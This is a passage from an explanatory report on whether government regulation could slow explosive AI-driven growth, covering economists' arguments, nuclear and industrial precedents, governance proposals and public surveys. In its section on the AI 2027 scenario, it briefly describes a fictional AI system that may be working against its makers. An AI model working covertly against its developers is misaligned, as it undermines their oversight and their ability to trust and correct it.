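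Shared discoveries would narrow that gap. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that if developers share their improvements, progress across a whole industry can amplify itself even when no single developer's progress does. A rule that made developers keep new methods secret could therefore slow the industry without delaying any particular model. A review that let them publish their methods while they waited for approval would slow it less.

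The models also leave out accidents. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and a review that prevented a similar incident would save some of the time lost to such a pause.

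## Expert arguments and forecasts on whether regulation would hold

Most researchers who expect AI to bring explosive economic growth think governments would drop rules that deprived them of great wealth or military power. Sceptics point out that rich countries have kept expensive rules on housing, energy and medicine for decades. Judging by past technologies, a restriction lasts longer if a country loses little by keeping it, or if its main rivals accept it too. Most of the arguments below date from 2023 to 2025, before the US government had ever forced an AI model off the market.

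### Why governments might drop the rules

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth, which on their scale means a 10% to 33% chance. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% in a year, and they assume AI that can do most or all human work. The range is their judgement rather than a calculated result, and it refers to regulation that would hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. They accept that regulation could cause shorter delays.

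Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that many governments would keep strict rules on AI for decades. They acknowledge that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that governments can easily find the data centres involved, which makes regulation easier. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from working unsupervised in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. But they argue that AI that could replace most workers would be worth far more than any other recent invention, and that states would also want it for defence.

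They also expect enforcement to get harder as training takes less computing power. They cite estimates from image recognition that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^26 in about two and a half to four and a half years. A rule that applied above 10^27 operations would then miss it. The government could lower the threshold, but each time it did, it would have to monitor many more computers.

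However, the most capable models would probably still need the largest data centres. A rule on large training runs could therefore keep slowing the leading developers, who matter most for an intelligence explosion, even after smaller developers had caught up with older models.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, puts more weight on competition between states. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he imagined the United States refusing to allow construction that would make its people enormously richer. The United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai by offering businesses a favourable environment, could allow it and raise its income a hundredfold. Other governments would see the results and loosen their own rules, partly for fear of falling behind militarily. Cheap AI lawyers would also help companies get through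 the remaining paperwork.

A small country would struggle to act as a haven on its own, because advanced chips and the machines that make them are under export controls. It would need the consent of the countries that control the supply, at least until it could make its own chips. The argument is stronger for a haven inside the United States or China.

Such a haven might not need many new sites at first. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman suggested converting car factories to make robots, much as American industry switched to military production in the Second World War. He estimated that the world's car industry could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. Existing factories have buildings and power connections, so converting them would probably require fewer permits than building new ones.

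### Special economic zones in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how competition could defeat a requirement that companies get approval to use their own AI systems internally. In October 2027, the public learns from a leaked memo that the newest AI system at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders call for a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using the system for its own research.

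In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. China later offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. In 2028 both countries create special economic zones, where companies can build robot factories without the usual red tape.

A zone would let a government keep its rules everywhere else, so fewer people would oppose it than a national repeal. China did something similar in 1980, when it opened Shenzhen and three other areas to foreign investors on special terms. The American decision in 2024 to exempt many subsidised chip factories from environmental review is a much milder example. But a zone needs land and power, and the local votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that many communities would not want one.

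*AI 2027* is a detailed guess, and the committee's narrow vote is invented. In the other ending, the committee slows down. *AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation. It is more useful for showing how a government could abandon an approval gate than for estimating how likely that is.

### Why the rules might survive

Early in 2023 the economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He went through four large sectors and found that politics held each of them back more than technology did:

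- Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of local limits on building.
- New power plants and transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- In transport, the United States had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years.
- The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry.

Computers and the internet had not solved these problems, and Dourado saw no reason why AI would. He expected AI to transform media, where companies need no permits, but media is only about 2% of the world economy.

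His argument assumes that voters and officials would behave much as they do now even if they lost far more because of the rules. Some of the rules he describes have since changed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the supersonic ban, and the permitting law of December 2026 sets deadlines for many energy projects. But both changes took decades, and neither removes the need for approval altogether.

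A reply posted with *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* on the forum LessWrong points out that growth could come from a sector Dourado left out. If the semiconductor industry grew by 30% a year, it could become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040, even if his four sectors stagnated. At 100% a year, it could do so by around 2030. Chip factories need permits too, but building one requires agreement from far fewer people than changing housing policy in every large city.

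Samuel Hammond, an economist, replied directly to Erdil and Besiroglu in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth of 30% a year could last, partly because he thinks present institutions could not survive even a fraction of that pace. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which grew by about 10% a year for a long time, but Hammond notes that China started from a much poorer base. In his analogy, a car passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be fatal.

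Hammond concludes that anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is also predicting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime. For example, a government that wanted to double the number of power plants every year would have to take land from owners who refused to sell and stop them from delaying the work in court.

That is a serious obstacle, but governments have taken such steps before, especially in wartime. Within months of entering the Second World War, the United States stopped civilian car production and told manufacturers to make weapons. If leaders saw AI as equally urgent, they might do so again. Hammond's argument is also weaker for the software loop, which can run in existing data centres without needing anyone else's land.

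### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need time to learn whether a system is safe and regulators require evidence.

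One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker reported good results, but an outside study in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next program slowly, even if the law doesn't require it.

They also doubt that competition between countries would remove these safeguards. If a country lets unsafe AI into its hospitals, its own patients suffer most, so its government has a reason to keep the rules even if a rival drops them. Driverless cars give this view some support. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the business the following year, while Waymo, which had a better safety record,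 kept expanding.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may be right about hospitals, but it is much weaker for AI research. A bad line of training code usually wastes some computer time and harms nobody, so developers can adopt AI coding tools without waiting for proof that the tools are safe. About a year after the essay was published, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic.

### Whether rules tighten as the stakes rise

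Faster progress could also make governments stricter. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* uses an economic model in which society learns about a new technology's risks as it spreads. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves, because a mistake would do more damage and waiting allows time to learn about the risks. Companies would still move too fast, because other people would bear part of the damage.

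The model describes what a sensible government should do, and a real government might not do it. But voters could press it to. Wiblin suggested to Shulman that people whose incomes had risen tenfold in a few years would have more to lose and would pay more for safety. However, the economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that new goods can reverse the usual link between wealth and willingness to give up consumption for safety. For example, people might accept more risk to get a treatment that added decades to their lives.

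Shulman expects such benefits to create strong pressure against a long delay. He told Wiblin and Harris that voters would demand more progress if they knew it could quickly cure diseases that were killing people. He also thought people might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. Even that slower growth would be more than three times Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold.

### Whether ordinary law can keep up

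Even a government that wants to control AI may be unable to do so with the usual legal tools. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, rejects the idea that AI is a "normal technology" that normal legal methods can handle. Governments have always moved more slowly than industry, but she sees a newer problem in regulators' lack of knowledge. A regulator can buy a car and crash it to test its safety, but most of the relevant information about a frontier model is inside the company, and no established science predicts what the model will do. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, required developers to report the results of certain safety tests but didn't specify the tests.

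Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained and tested each model, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The government could quickly stop a model's use by suspending its registration. New York has since been preparing to register large developers from 2027, though not in order to give the state that power.

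This switch would work mainly through customers, so it would do little to stop a developer using its own model for research. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should cover purely internal use. A register could still help the government decide when a stricter rule is needed, because officials would know more about what the models could do.

She also proposes "regulatory markets". The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to write the technical rules. AI developers would have to choose one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. Developers might choose the most lenient one, so the government would have to keep checking that each regulator's methods achieved the required result. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be a step towards such a market.

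Regulation can delay AI progress even when lawmakers act slowly. A law that targets the wrong risk may fail to stop a dangerous model, but an outdated approval requirement can still hold up a harmless one for years. Hadfield's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that governments would regulate AI well than to doubt that they could slow it.

### American nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a promising technology that regulation stopped. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about 30 years.

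Stricter rules raised the cost of building nuclear reactors. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of building a reactor more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He argued that regulators demanded safer reactors partly because there were more of them, and twice as many reactors, each as risky as before, could be expected to have twice as many accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators ordered further changes, and utilities had to rebuild parts of plants already under construction.

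Experts still disagree about how much of the increase came from regulation. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs fell in South Korea and rose much less in France than in the United States, which means nuclear plants don't have to become more expensive over time. But France and South Korea also built standard designs in series, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of American rules.

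In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because some of the extra supervision served to prove that the work met the rules.

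Utilities also needed fewer new plants. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made a plant that took ten years to build very expensive to finance. The wave of cancellations began several years before Three Mile Island.

Shulman considers civil nuclear power a poor guide to AI. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but could not supply the whole world with it, so one willing country could capture only a small part of the possible benefit. No country became militarily helpless because it built too few reactors. Rich countries could also restrict nuclear power without losing much, because they had coal and gas. He makes a similar argument about genetically modified crops.

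Recent American policy partly supports him. After AI increased demand for electricity, the government ordered faster reviews of new reactors but kept the licence requirement. This suggests that strong economic pressure may shorten an approval process long before it removes it.

### British machines and nuclear weapons

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain during the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. To protect its lead, Britain banned the export of important machines and the emigration of the skilled workers who could build them. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and many workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped set up a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery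 in 1843.

These laws restricted exports but let British factories use the machines, so they are a better precedent for chip export licences than for domestic rules on training models. Knowledge of AI methods can spread as Slater's did, when a researcher changes jobs, and a model's weights fit on a few hard drives. Advanced chips are harder to copy because making them requires lithography machines with thousands of specialised parts, too many for a spy to memorise.

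Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect but has not failed completely. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, but those nine include the United States, Russia and China. A similar result for AI would keep it from most countries, but the great powers, which are the most likely to start an intelligence explosion, would continue developing it.

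### An agreement between rivals

Shulman's argument depends on countries fearing one another, so an agreement that reduced that fear would weaken his argument. He accepts that a deal between the great powers could bring a "significant slowdown". Such a deal would take far more cooperation than the restrictions on nuclear power or genetically modified crops, which individual countries adopted without a global agreement. Governments would also have to prepare early, because they might need to track AI chips to detect cheating, and Shulman warns that the systems and treaties for this could take years to set up. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some tracking.

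*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the "AI 2027" team, now recommends such a deal. In the scenario, the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, then arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

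Even in that scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. An industrial explosion could therefore happen even if the software loop were successfully limited. The plan describes a desired outcome and does not predict that the two governments will agree.

### Surveys and forecasts

Few surveys have asked experts directly whether regulation would prevent very rapid AI progress. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), mostly leaves the question out. Its median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people is 2047. But respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the forecast could be correct even if a country banned such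 machines from hospitals for decades.

The survey also included a question about the argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those who answered gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. The question didn't mention regulation, so respondents may have differed in whether they allowed for it.

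Other surveys, by the Pew Research Center and by Gallup, show what people want from regulation or how far they trust it.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Which pace of AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | Slower than now 35%; current pace 27%; faster 38% |
| Pew, August to October 2024 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | Are you more concerned that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough: 58% of adults, 56% of experts |
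| Pew, same survey | Same | How confident are you that the government will regulate AI effectively? | Little or no confidence: 62% of adults, 53% of experts |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | Yes: 80% |

These answers suggest that a politician could win support for stricter rules. But most respondents had very little to lose from slower AI in 2024 and 2025. Their support might weaken if a delay meant giving up a much higher income or a cure for a relative's illness, or it might grow after a serious accident.

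Explicit forecasts are rarer than arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth this century about a 50% chance if AI can do most or all human work. They consider regulation a more serious obstacle than physical limits or a preference for human-made goods, and they give each of those two a 1% to 10% chance of blocking explosive growth. Shulman declined to give a number and said he would be happy to debate whether the chance of a regulatory slowdown was 10% or 90%. Neither Hammond nor Dourado gave a probability for regulation.

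All of these forecasts need updating because in June 2026 the US government cut off access to two leading models in one evening, despite competition from China, and then backed down in less than three weeks. Erdil and Besiroglu would have to consider that a government can act faster than a legislature, while their critics would have to consider that it may not keep a restriction in place for long.
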